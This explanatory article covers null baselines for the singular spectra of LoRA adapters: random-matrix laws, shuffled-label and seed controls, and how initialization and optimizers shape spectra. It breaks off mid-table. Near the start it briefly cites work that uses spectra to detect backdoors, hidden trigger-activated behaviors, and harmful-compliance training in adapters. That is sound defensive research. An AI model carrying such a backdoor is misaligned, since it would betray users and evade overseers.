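# Random-matrix, shuffled-label and seed baselines for the singular spectra of LoRA adapters

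## What an adapter's singular values are and why they need a reference

A language model computes mostly with weight matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task or a manner of answering. This changes each weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources because it keeps W frozen and trains only a compact form of ΔW, called the adapter. Public repositories hold many trained adapters, and anyone can study their weights without running the model.

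Researchers usually examine an adapter's update through its singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of a set of directions. The rank limit, random initialization, optimizer and inputs all shape these values, whatever the task, so the values alone are not enough to show whether training made a simple, targeted change (a few large values followed by small ones) or a diffuse one (values of similar size). Baselines show what the values would look like without the learning in question. Some come from random matrix theory or from scrambling a trained adapter, while others need a new training run with shuffled labels or a different random seed.

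Researchers already rely heavily on these spectra. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses singular values and summaries of them as features to identify an adapter's training objective. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, using five numbers per weight matrix, four of them derived from the singular values. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed adapters through training on math problems. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the spectrum grew more concentrated at every learning rate. Under supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given solutions, it spread out at moderate learning rates. Both methods used the same problems,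 so subject matter does not explain the difference. They traced it to one step in the training rule, which subtracts the average reward among answers to the same prompt.

### The update and its singular values

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) restricts the update to an m × n weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = γBA, where B is m × r and A is r × n. The user picks r, the nominal rank, before training. With m = n = 4,096 and r = 16, the two factors hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero and A at random values, so ΔW is zero when training begins.

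The scaling factor γ is usually lora_alpha/r, where lora_alpha is a setting. The documentation of the widely used PEFT library (Hugging Face, *LoRA*) also describes a variant with γ = lora_alpha/√r. For lora_alpha = 32 and r = 16, the first rule gives γ = 2 and the second gives γ = 8, so the same B and A give singular values four times as large under the second. A comparison of two adapters' sizes therefore has to include γ.

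A small example shows what singular values are. Let r = 2 and lora_alpha = 4, so that γ = 2. Let B have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let A have the rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Then ΔW has the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It maps the input (1, 1, 0) to (6, 6, 0), which is six times as long. It maps (1, −1, 0) to (2, −2, 0), which is twice as long, and (0, 0, 1) to zero. Because the three inputs are perpendicular to one another, as are the two nonzero outputs, the stretching factors 6, 2 and 0 are the singular values of ΔW.

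Every matrix has such a description, called its singular value decomposition. It consists of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, and factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, called singular values, such that ΔW turns vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ. The ordered list of singular values is the singular spectrum, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, called its energy, which here is 36 + 4 = 40. The first direction accounts for 90% of the energy and the second for 10%.

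Singular values don't specify the directions in which an adapter acts, so two adapters can have identical singular values and act on entirely different inputs. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters* found this limitation in a pilot study, where the size and shape of the spectrum could not identify the training objective, and added features that compare singular vectors.

### Five summaries that can disagree

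Papers rarely print whole spectra and instead report a single number meant to measure how many directions the update really uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared five such measures. The table applies them to the worked example and to a made-up adapter of nominal rank 16 with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1. In the formulas, pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is the share of energy in direction i, and qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ is the corresponding share without squaring.

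| Summary | Definition | Spectrum 6, 2 | Spectrum 10, then fifteen 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 2 | 16 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which the k largest pᵢ add up to at least 0.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 1.75 | 9.95 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 1.11 | 1.15 |

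The second adapter uses all 16 of its directions by the threshold count, but barely more than one by the stable rank. The top direction holds 87% of the energy, and fifteen weak directions share the rest. Both calculations are correct, but they give the weak directions different weight. The threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 11% of σ₁ reduces the count from 16 to 1.

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank* as a version of rank that could take fractional values. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. The entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, and the exponential converts it into the number of equal singular values that would have the same entropy. Stable rank addresses a different problem, that a tiny change to a matrix can change its ordinary rank. *Sampling from large matrices* describes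 it as "a stable relaxation of the rank". Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a matrix whose singular values halve at each step has full rank at any size, yet its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

Stable rank has the opposite weakness to the threshold count, because it depends only on the top direction's share of the total energy. In an example from Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial, *Effective Dimensionality*, energies of 2, 2 and energies of 2, 1, 1 both give 2 on the index that corresponds to stable rank, while the participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.67. Del Giudice also stresses that these measures are descriptive and do not separate signal from noise.

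Such disagreements occur in real training. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) measured the change that single training steps make to a GPT-2 Small adapter with r = 128. Each step updates both factors, so the resulting change in the weights can have rank up to 256. The numerical rank, which counts singular values above a small tolerance, was close to 256 for every optimizer. But the steps of AdamW, a standard optimizer, were concentrated in few directions as measured by entropy and stable rank.

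Numbers from two papers are comparable only when the formula and the divisor match, and the same name can refer to different formulas. Liu and colleagues compute "effective rank" from the squared shares pᵢ, which for the made-up adapter gives 2.1 instead of 9.95. *BoostLoRA* (2026) defines the participation ratio as (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², which gives 5.4 instead of 1.3. Some papers also divide by the maximum rank, which for adapters might mean r or the smaller side of the matrix. A stable rank of 1.15 is 7% of a nominal rank of 16 but only 0.03% of 4,096.

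### The factors are not unique

An adapter's singular values are taken from the product BA, rather than from the factors B and A stored in the adapter file, because many pairs of factors give the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix C, the pair BC and C⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, since (BC)(C⁻¹A) = BA.

In the worked example, the product is the sum of two components, the first column of B times the first row of A and the second column of B times the second row of A. Both have size √5, about 2.24, before scaling by γ (size here is the square root of the energy). If C has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new first factor has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and the new second factor has the rows (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0). Their product is unchanged, but the two components have sizes 3 and 1. An analyst would call the components equally important in the first case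 and very unequal in the second, although the model would behave identically in both.

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) states that "rank indices carry no intrinsic identity". *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that, under the conditions of its theorem, rewriting the factors can give the effect of deleting one component any size from the smallest nonzero singular value of BA upward.

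The singular values of B alone and of A alone also change with C, but those of the product BA do not, which is why the spectrum is taken from ΔW. *W2T* (2026) builds its description of adapters on this invariance. The choice of C still causes difficulty for baselines that permute the entries of B and A.

### Nulls and p-values

Suppose the top direction of an adapter holds 87% of its energy. Whether that is high depends on how much the top direction would hold in an adapter without the structure of interest. A null is a specified procedure for generating such adapters or their spectra. The p-value is the probability that the null produces a value at least as extreme as the observed one.

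Most nulls have no known formula for this probability, so analysts simulate. They draw N spectra from the null and count the number b that match or exceed the observed value. If the observed spectrum also came from the null, it would be one of N + 1 draws from the same source, equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that b or fewer of the other draws reach it is (b + 1)/(N + 1). This is the add-one Monte Carlo p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the simpler fraction b/N is too small. If 4 of 999 null adapters reach 87%, then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

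The add-one correction matters when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, b/N will be exactly zero for about 30 of them, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Adapter studies have the same problem because they test several singular values in each of many weight matrices. In *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) audited 684 such matrices using the add-one formula with 999 draws for each, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.001. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the share of false discoveries, at a level of 10%. At nominal rank 64, a single unusual singular value passes that procedure only if its p-value is at most 0.10/64, or 0.0016. With 99 draws, the smallest possible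 p-value would be 0.01, so a lone outlier could not pass however large it was.

A small p-value is evidence against the null as a whole and does not identify which part is wrong. A null that omits some uninteresting feature of training will fail because of that feature. Ahnouch and Elaachak therefore treat the choice of null as part of the scientific claim.

### Low rank by construction

The simplest example of a wrong null is one that lets an adapter have any rank. Every output of BA is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so ΔW has at most r nonzero singular values, regardless of the data or whether training achieved anything. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, at least 4,080 singular values are exactly zero. Participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank cannot exceed the ordinary rank, so none of them can exceed 16.

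By a formula that Altaf gives, a matrix of independent random entries would have a stable rank of about a quarter of 4,096, or 1,024. The stable rank of any rank-16 adapter is at least 64 times lower, even if B and A are pure random numbers. A test against fully random matrices would give the smallest p-value that the number of draws allows, but only because someone set r to 16. Low rank is therefore no evidence that an adapter has learned anything. It can be a finding about a full-size update, where nothing limits the rank in advance, but even there a number means little alone. Altaf initially took one update to be diffuse because its threshold count was 97% of full rank, before comparing other measures with noise.

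The original argument for LoRA did not depend on this mistake. Hu and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning needs only a low "intrinsic rank", and their main evidence was accuracy. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 with adapters on two kinds of attention matrix scored 73.4% at r = 1 and 73.5% at r = 64. These scores are good evidence that one direction per matrix was enough for the task, but they don't show how the singular values of a trained rank-64 adapter should fall off. Hu and colleagues did use references for the singular directions, comparing adapters from two random seeds with each other and with a pair of random Gaussian matrices.

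A spectral test can examine only the pattern among the up to r nonzero singular values that the adapter's design allows. Each family of baselines keeps some features of the adapter or its training and removes others.

| Baseline | Holds fixed | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Marchenko-Pastur law | shape of the matrix, typical size of its entries | all other structure, including the rank limit |
| Random factors | m, n, r and the scale of the factors | everything else that training put into B and A |
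| Permuted factors | r and the values of the entries in B and A | the arrangement of those entries |
| Random directions in merged weights | the pretrained layer's spectrum, the strength of the update | any alignment between the update and the pretrained weights |
| Power-law fit | the largest observed values | nothing; it describes a tail and needs a separate null |
| Shuffled-label training | model, inputs, optimizer, amount of training | the link between inputs and targets |
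| Repeated seeds | task, data, settings | the particular random start and data order |

How a null is built can matter as much as which kind it is. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses a control that shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix, which keeps their magnitudes but destroys the correlations between them. Applied to an adapter's ΔW, this would also destroy the rank limit and bring back the problem of the 4,096 × 4,096 example, so for adapters the entries have to be shuffled within the factors. The random-direction null in *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) uses the layer's measured spectrum, which is a closer match than an idealized random matrix. For shuffled labels, *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) matched the control networks in training duration and degree of convergence, since a difference in either could alter a spectrum regardless of the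 labels.

Altaf calls beating a noise baseline "necessary but not sufficient", because the difference between any two trained matrices beats it. The training-based controls are harder to beat and take more compute, since each needs at least one extra run. They also test different things. Close agreement between seeds shows that a spectrum is repeatable, but the optimizer and the inputs can make it repeatable even when the labels are random.

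## How initialization, optimizer and hyperparameters shape the spectrum

A LoRA adapter trained on labels unrelated to its inputs still acquires a singular spectrum, usually a decaying one. A short calculation gives the shape of this spectrum, assuming the standard initialization (B = 0, A random) and that A stays close to its initial value.

### The spectrum without signal

Let x be a layer's input vector and let e be the output error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one training example, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is exᵀ, so each of its rows is a multiple of x. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, write the gradient in this form for a broad class of losses. In logistic regression, e is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The gradient G for a training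 step is the sum of these products over the batch.

LoRA passes G on to the two factors. By the chain rule, the gradient is γGAᵀ for B and γBᵀG for A. Since B starts at zero, the first gradient for A is zero too. If A stays at its starting value A₀, gradient descent with learning rate η gives

B = −ηγ(ΣG)A₀ᵀ, and therefore ΔW = γBA₀ = −ηγ²(ΣG)A₀ᵀA₀,

where ΣG is the sum of the gradients over all steps so far. Hao, Cao and Mou derived this in *FLORA* (2024) for γ = 1, and Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, give the version with γ². When r is much smaller than n, the rows of A₀ are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ then keeps, up to scale, only the part of each gradient row that lies in a random r-dimensional subspace.

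Suppose the labels are uninformative, so that the errors average zero, are unrelated to the inputs and vary equally in all output directions. Each row of ΣG is then a randomly weighted sum of training inputs, which tends to be largest in the directions where the inputs are largest. Let K be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, which is their covariance without the mean subtracted. Early in training, and for a layer with many outputs, the squared singular values of ΔW are roughly proportional to the eigenvalues of the r × r matrix A₀KA₀ᵀ. These eigenvalues are the average squared lengths of the compressed inputs A₀x along the matrix's eigenvectors.

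In a small example, four uncorrelated input features have average squares 16, 1, 2 and 1, and A₀ has the rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Then A₀KA₀ᵀ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and eigenvalues 9 and 1. The adapter's two singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the top direction holds 90% of the energy, although the labels were noise. This decay comes entirely from the uneven inputs, since both eigenvalues would be 5 and the singular values would be equal if all four features had an average square of 5.

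The same thing happens at realistic sizes. Suppose n = 4,096, r = 16, and one input direction carries half of the total input energy, with the rest split equally among the other 4,095. A random A₀ keeps about r/n = 1/256 of the strong direction's energy, which typically gives one eigenvalue near 17 and fifteen near 1. The top singular value is then about four times the others, and the stable rank is about 1.9. If the input energy were spread evenly, the stable rank would be well above 10. Raising r to 64 leaves the stable rank at about 2.0, so the ratio of stable rank to nominal rank falls from 12% to 3%. An analyst could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the task needed only a couple of directions.

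Real errors are less regular than the formula assumes. Shuffling labels preserves their overall frequencies, and while the model adjusts to those frequencies, the average error times the average input adds another direction. Errors also vary more in some output directions than in others, which makes the spectrum more uneven. The formula is therefore a guide to what a trained control will look like, but it cannot replace one.

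In *MultiLoRA*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared adapters of nominal rank 64 on LLaMA-7B with full fine-tuning and found that a small group of top singular vectors dominated the adapters. They saw the same pattern on other datasets and in public adapters, and attributed it to LoRA's structure. Its recurrence across datasets suggests that no particular task is responsible. But uneven inputs, which language models have on any text, could also produce the pattern, and the comparison included no run without signal to distinguish this cause from the low-rank form.

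### Longer training can reverse the order

The proportionality to the input eigenvalues holds only while the errors are roughly constant. As training fits the labels, the errors shrink fastest along input directions with large eigenvalues. For a single linear layer with squared-error loss and a frozen A, a direction with eigenvalue λ grows in proportion to (1 − e^(−λτ))/√λ, where τ is the learning rate times training time.

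In the example, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. At τ = 0.01, the direction with the stronger inputs has a singular value 2.9 times the other. At τ = 0.39, the two singular values are equal. At convergence, the direction with the weaker inputs has the larger singular value, by a factor of 3, because fitting the same noise with a weaker input takes larger weights. The exact least-squares solution for B that Zhu and colleagues derive shows the same effect because it contains the inverse of the compressed covariance.

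The same uninformative labels can give a steep spectrum, a flat one, or a steep one with the directions exchanged, depending on when training stops. A control trained for a tenth of the adapter's steps could have a quite different spectrum just because it stopped earlier.

### How far A moves

There is good evidence that A stays nearly frozen under plain gradient descent. A begins to move only after B has grown, and Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that training A as well changes the formula for ΔW only by terms of order η³. Hao and colleagues show that the relative change in A is at most about (ηL)²/(1 − (ηL)²), where L is an upper limit on the size of the summed gradient. This bound is 1% for ηL = 0.1 but 96% for ηL = 0.7, where it is no longer very useful. In their small experiment, on one 768 × 768 layer of a simple image classifier with r = 8, training B alone performed close to full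 LoRA.

Most of the evidence from language models concerns how training changes A. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained A matrices of RoBERTa adapters reflected their initialization but hardly the task, and *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) reports the same for LLaMA2-7B. But *LoRA-FA* (2023) compared A before and after fine-tuning on LLaMA3-8B and found that it had changed. The distribution of its entries had shifted toward a Gaussian, though it kept traces of the initial distribution.

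In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with both factors starting at nonzero values and found that the magnitudes of A and B barely changed while the loss fell considerably. Constant magnitude is weaker evidence than constant direction, since a matrix can change direction without changing magnitude. The paper's theory, which treats gradients as random noise, predicts that with the standard initialization the energy of ΔW at first grows at r/n times the rate in full fine-tuning, or 1/256 in the example above.

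*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that LoRA often settles in poor solutions near its initialization, and attributes this to "lazy" dynamics, in which a model fits its data with very small weight changes. Randomly switching adapters off early in training raised the math accuracy of a LLaMA-2-7B adapter from 42% to 56%. This is at best indirect evidence that staying near initialization hurts, because the method also spreads learning more evenly across layers, which could explain the gain.

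### Strong directions grow first, if A can move

When labels do carry information, there is some best update for the layer, called the target, and its singular values measure the strength of each of its parts. Theorists use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, to study how an adapter approaches this target. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra find in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the adapter's singular values grow in order of target strength, and that surplus ones go to zero when the adapter's nominal rank exceeds the target's rank.

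This seems hard to square with a frozen A, and the two results do belong to different regimes. Consider a single target direction of strength s with γ = 1, and let a and b be the sizes of A and B along it. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

starting from a = a₀ and b = 0. If a₀² is much larger than s, then a hardly changes, and the singular value ab approaches s as s(1 − e^(−a₀²t)). The rate does not depend on s, so all directions grow in proportion and the spectrum keeps its shape throughout. If a₀² is much smaller than s, the two factors amplify each other. The singular value then grows roughly like e^(2st), and strong directions race ahead.

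Suppose the target strengths are 4 and 1 and a₀² = 0.01. The stronger direction reaches half its target at about t = 0.9, when the weaker one is still near 0.015. An adapter stopped there would appear to have rank one, with more than 99.9% of its energy in the top direction. The weaker direction reaches half its target at about t = 3, and the final ratio is 4 to 1. With a₀² = 100, the ratio would be close to 4 from the start. The scale of the random initialization can therefore determine whether a partly trained adapter appears to have rank one.

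In practice A does not begin aligned with the target. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, analyze a target that differs from the pretrained one in a single direction. They find that the factors first turn toward that direction, and then the loss falls. Both phases take time inversely proportional to the target's strength. A smaller initialization improves the alignment and lowers the final error, but lengthens the alignment phase. That length depends only logarithmically on the initial scale, so halving the scale adds little time.

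*SDS-LoRA* (2026) provides some evidence of self-reinforcing growth in trained adapters. It reports that A and B have stable ranks far below r, and that their uneven singular values concentrate later gradients on the directions that already dominate. Each matrix's gradient passes through the other matrix, so directions that already have larger singular values receive larger steps.

### Adam and Muon

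Most adapters are trained with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. For each entry, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step both averages contain a single gradient, so the ratio is +1 or −1, and every entry of B moves by the learning rate η, however weak its gradient was. So after one step, B is the same size whether the labels are informative or random.

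Keeping only the signs of the gradient also changes the shape of the spectrum. In the four-feature example, the two columns of the gradient for B have a correlation of 4/5. For Gaussian errors, taking signs reduces this to (2/π)arcsin(0.8), about 0.59, and the ratio of the singular values falls from 3 to about 2. This adapter's spectrum would therefore look surprisingly flat compared with a no-signal prediction based on plain gradient descent.

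Adam also weakens the argument that A stays near its initial value A₀. At the second step the gradient for A is tiny, but Adam rescales it, so each entry of A moves by about 0.7η with the usual constants, where η is the learning rate. If the entries of A start at a typical size of 1/√4,096, about 0.016, and η is 0.0002, an entry can move by its starting size in about 80 steps of size η in one direction. Whether A stays near A₀ therefore depends on how consistently its gradients point the same way.

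Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analyze this case by replacing Adam with pure sign steps. With a suitably scaled learning rate, the contribution of changes in A to what the layer learns shrinks as 1/√r, so it is half as large at nominal rank 64 as at 16. They conclude that, as rank grows, the adapter acts more like a fixed random projection followed by a trained B. But in the same analysis the output of A grows with the width of the layer, which could not happen if A were frozen. The 1/√r result is therefore better evidence that B does most of the learning than that A stays fixed.

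Muon, a newer optimizer, has the opposite effect on the spectrum from plain gradient descent. It sets all nonzero singular values of each matrix's update to roughly 1, so weak directions move as far as strong ones. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, trained adapters of nominal rank 8 on RoBERTa-Base and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Under Muon, the singular values of the product rose almost in parallel, and the effective rank stayed close to 8 in every layer. AdamW was less consistent, and in some matrices the larger singular values grew faster than the rest.

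They also ran a simplified problem with target singular values of 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Plain gradient descent learned the 8 first. A version of Muon without momentum raised all five values together, so the smallest reached its target first and the largest last. The target has an effective rank of 3.8. During training, the effective rank of the learned matrix rises towards 3.8 from near 1 under gradient descent and falls towards it from near 5 under the Muon-like method. Two unfinished adapters for the same target could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how complex the task is.

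Other measurements show a difference in the same direction. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature*, Muon's steps were spread over more directions than AdamW's, which were concentrated in few. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found higher stable rank in attention weights trained with Muon, though it measured whole weight matrices rather than adapters.

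### Rank, scaling factor and weight decay

With enough training, an adapter can use as many directions as its nominal rank allows. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) shows that in a matrix-approximation problem, gradient flow ends at the r largest singular values of the target. With the five targets above and r = 3, the final spectrum would be 8, 5 and 3, with no sign of the other two directions.

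Changing r can change γ and the best learning rate. Under the rule γ = lora_alpha/r, doubling r halves γ unless the user adjusts lora_alpha. Chen and colleagues find that the best learning rate falls as 1/√r when γ is constant, so an adapter with four times the rank needs half the learning rate. When γ is proportional to 1/r, they find that it stays about the same. A sweep over ranks at a single learning rate can therefore compare well-trained adapters with badly trained ones.

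In a finished adapter, γ has no effect on the energy shares, effective rank or stable rank, but it strongly affects training because it multiplies the gradients as well as the product. Zhang and colleagues give exact conversion rules, under which multiplying γ by 4 when B starts at zero is the same as multiplying B's learning rate by 16 under gradient descent, or by 4 under Adam. In their test network, runs that followed these rules had identical loss curves, and runs that broke them diverged.

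*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) adds that γ changes the curvature of the loss with respect to the factors, and with it the largest stable learning rate. In practice, *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports that at fixed rank a scaling factor of 2 made training slow, while values from 4 to 16 gave the best balance of speed and stability.

Weight decay shrinks the factors and can remove weak directions. If the loss is half the squared distance to the target plus (c/2) times the sum of the squared entries of A and B, the best solution subtracts c from every target singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. With c = 1, the targets 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7 become 7, 4, 2, 0.5 and 0. AdamW instead multiplies the weights by slightly less than one at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.01, this shrinks each factor by only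 2% over 10,000 steps, so weight decay will have little effect on the spectrum of many adapters. At a decay setting of 1, its effect would be large.

Some methods replace the random initialization. PiSSA, for example, builds the initial factors A₀ and B₀ from the largest singular values of the pretrained matrix and subtracts their product from the frozen weights. The update is then γ(BA − B₀A₀), which can have rank 2r. Decomposing BA alone would mostly measure the pretrained model.

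### What a control has to match

A control that is supposed to isolate the effect of the labels has to share the other ingredients of these calculations.

| Setting | What goes wrong if the control differs |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including prompt format and length | K changes, and with it the spectrum expected from noise |
| Distribution and scale of the random start, and which factor starts at zero | directions may grow in proportion in one run and one after another in the other |
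| Nominal rank | the cap moves, and γ may move with it |
| Scaling factor γ | B in effect has a different learning rate |
| Optimizer and its constants | early spectra can be steep under one optimizer and flat under another |
| Learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps | growth stops at a different point |
| Weight decay | weak directions may survive in only one of the runs |

Random labels usually take longer to learn, so after the same number of steps, the shuffled-label control has larger remaining errors than the real adapter. Its factors are still growing, while the real adapter's may have nearly stopped. Training the control to the same loss makes the fit comparable but takes more steps, which gives A more time to move. Neither choice is clearly right, but saving both spectra at several points during training shows whether a difference between them appears under both.

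## The Marchenko-Pastur law as a reference for full-size updates

The Marchenko-Pastur law, a result from random-matrix theory, predicts the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers from the matrix's shape and the typical size of its entries. Unlike a shuffled-label control, it therefore needs no training run. The law is a poor null for a rank-limited adapter, but a departure from it in a full-size update is informative about training.

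### The law and its edges

Suppose the entries of an m × n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As m and n grow in a fixed ratio, the histogram of the singular values approaches a fixed curve. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give this curve for one particular σ. For any σ it is

f(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²ks), for s between s₋ and s₊,

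where k is the smaller of m and n, and the two ends of the range are

s₋ = σ|√m − √n| and s₊ = σ(√m + √n).

The range between them is the bulk, and s₊ is the edge. Textbooks often state the equivalent law for squared singular values. The entries don't have to be Gaussian, though very heavy-tailed entries can produce singular values beyond s₊.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix with σ = 1, the singular values range from 0 to an edge of 64 + 64 = 128. Their density curve is a quarter circle, and half of them lie below about 52. A 3,072 × 768 noise matrix with σ = 1 has no singular values near zero, because they lie between 27.7 and 83.1.

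The stable rank of noise follows directly. The matrix has mn entries whose squares average σ², so its energy is about σ²mn. The largest squared singular value is about σ²(√m + √n)². Dividing the first by the second cancels σ and leaves

mn/(√m + √n)².

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about 4,096²/128² = 1,024, or 25% of the maximum rank, so each singular direction holds at most about 0.1% of the energy.

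The percentage depends strongly on the matrix's shape. In the open language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 25% for the square 896 × 896 attention matrices and 49% for the 4,864 × 896 feed-forward matrices. Altaf checked the formula against the difference between two random initializations of this model, and it was accurate to within one percentage point for every shape. An update with a stable rank of 25% would therefore match noise in an attention matrix but be twice as concentrated as noise in a feed-forward matrix.

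### When a planted direction becomes visible

Now add a single direction of strength θ to the noise, so that the matrix is θuvᵀ plus random entries, where u and v are unit vectors unrelated to the noise. One might expect the top singular value to start rising as soon as θ is above zero. In fact, nothing happens to it until θ passes

σ(mn)^(1/4),

a limit named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge and its singular vectors are almost perpendicular to u and v. Above it, an outlier appears at

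√((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ.

For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with σ = 1, the threshold is 64, half the edge, and the outlier's position simplifies to θ + 4,096/θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give the squared cosine between the observed and planted singular vectors, which is 1 − σ²n/θ² for a square matrix.

| Planted strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the planted direction |
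|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 0 |
| 64 | 128 | 0 |
| 80 | 131.2 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 160 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 272 | 0.94 |

A planted direction weaker than the edge can still produce an outlier above the edge, because the noise adds to it. Multiplying the noisy matrix by v gives θu plus a random vector of length about 64, and tilting v slightly toward the noise makes the output longer still. The outlier therefore overstates the planted direction's strength, and when that strength is just above the threshold, the outlier's singular vectors align only weakly with u and v.

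A matrix whose spectrum has no outliers can still contain real directions below the threshold. Training could have added a hundred real directions of strength 50 to this matrix with little visible effect on the top of the spectrum. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that other tests would not do much better at detecting a single direction below the threshold. Their large-matrix formula gives a maximum detection rate of about 28% for any test with a 5% false-positive rate when the direction is at 75% of the threshold, averaged over all possible directions.

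### The edge is not a 5% test

A singular value above s₊ can still be noise. The edge s₊ is the limit that the largest singular value of a noise matrix approaches as the matrix grows, and in a finite matrix that value fluctuates around a point slightly below the edge. Ahnouch and Elaachak drew 5,000 pure-noise matrices of size 128 × 128 with σ = 1, for which the edge is 22.6, and the largest singular value was above the edge in 12.9% of them. At that false-positive rate, about 22 of the 168 attention and feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B would have a spurious outlier.

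Larger matrices don't remove these false positives. The fluctuations shrink relative to the edge, but so does the gap between the edge and the typical largest value, and the false-positive rate approaches about 17%. Raising the cutoff by 2σ left no false positives in the simulation, but it lowered the detection rate for a planted strength of 18 from 100% to 72%. It is better to simulate noise of the same shape and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of draws exceed. With that cutoff, Ahnouch and Elaachak detected a strength of 18 every time but a strength of 12 only 31% of the time. A strength of 12 is above the threshold here, which is 11.3, but its predicted outlier, at 22.67, is only 0.04 beyond the edge.

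Simulation gives the intended false-positive rate only if the noise has independent entries of equal variance. Ahnouch and Elaachak calibrated their procedure on such noise and then tested it on other kinds of pure noise. It should report a component in about 10% of cases, and did so in 9.4% when the assumption held. The rate rose to 44% with heavy-tailed entries, 90% with entries correlated in blocks, and 98% with rows that vary more in some directions than in others.

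The noise in a real update is probably closest to the 98% case, since uneven layer inputs make the gradients uneven even when the labels are uninformative. So even a model that learned nothing from its labels should produce an update with outliers.

### Five measures, one set of updates

Altaf trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles or Python code, with about the same number of tokens in each run. For Qwen only, Altaf also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred of two answers. For each update, Altaf computed the five summaries introduced earlier, divided them by the maximum rank and averaged them over the attention and feed-forward matrices. The noise reference was the difference between two random initializations.

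The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models.

| Summary, as a share of maximum rank | Noise, Qwen | Update, Qwen | Gap below noise, Qwen | Gap below noise, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1% of σ₁) | 0.996 | 0.973 | 2% | 5% |
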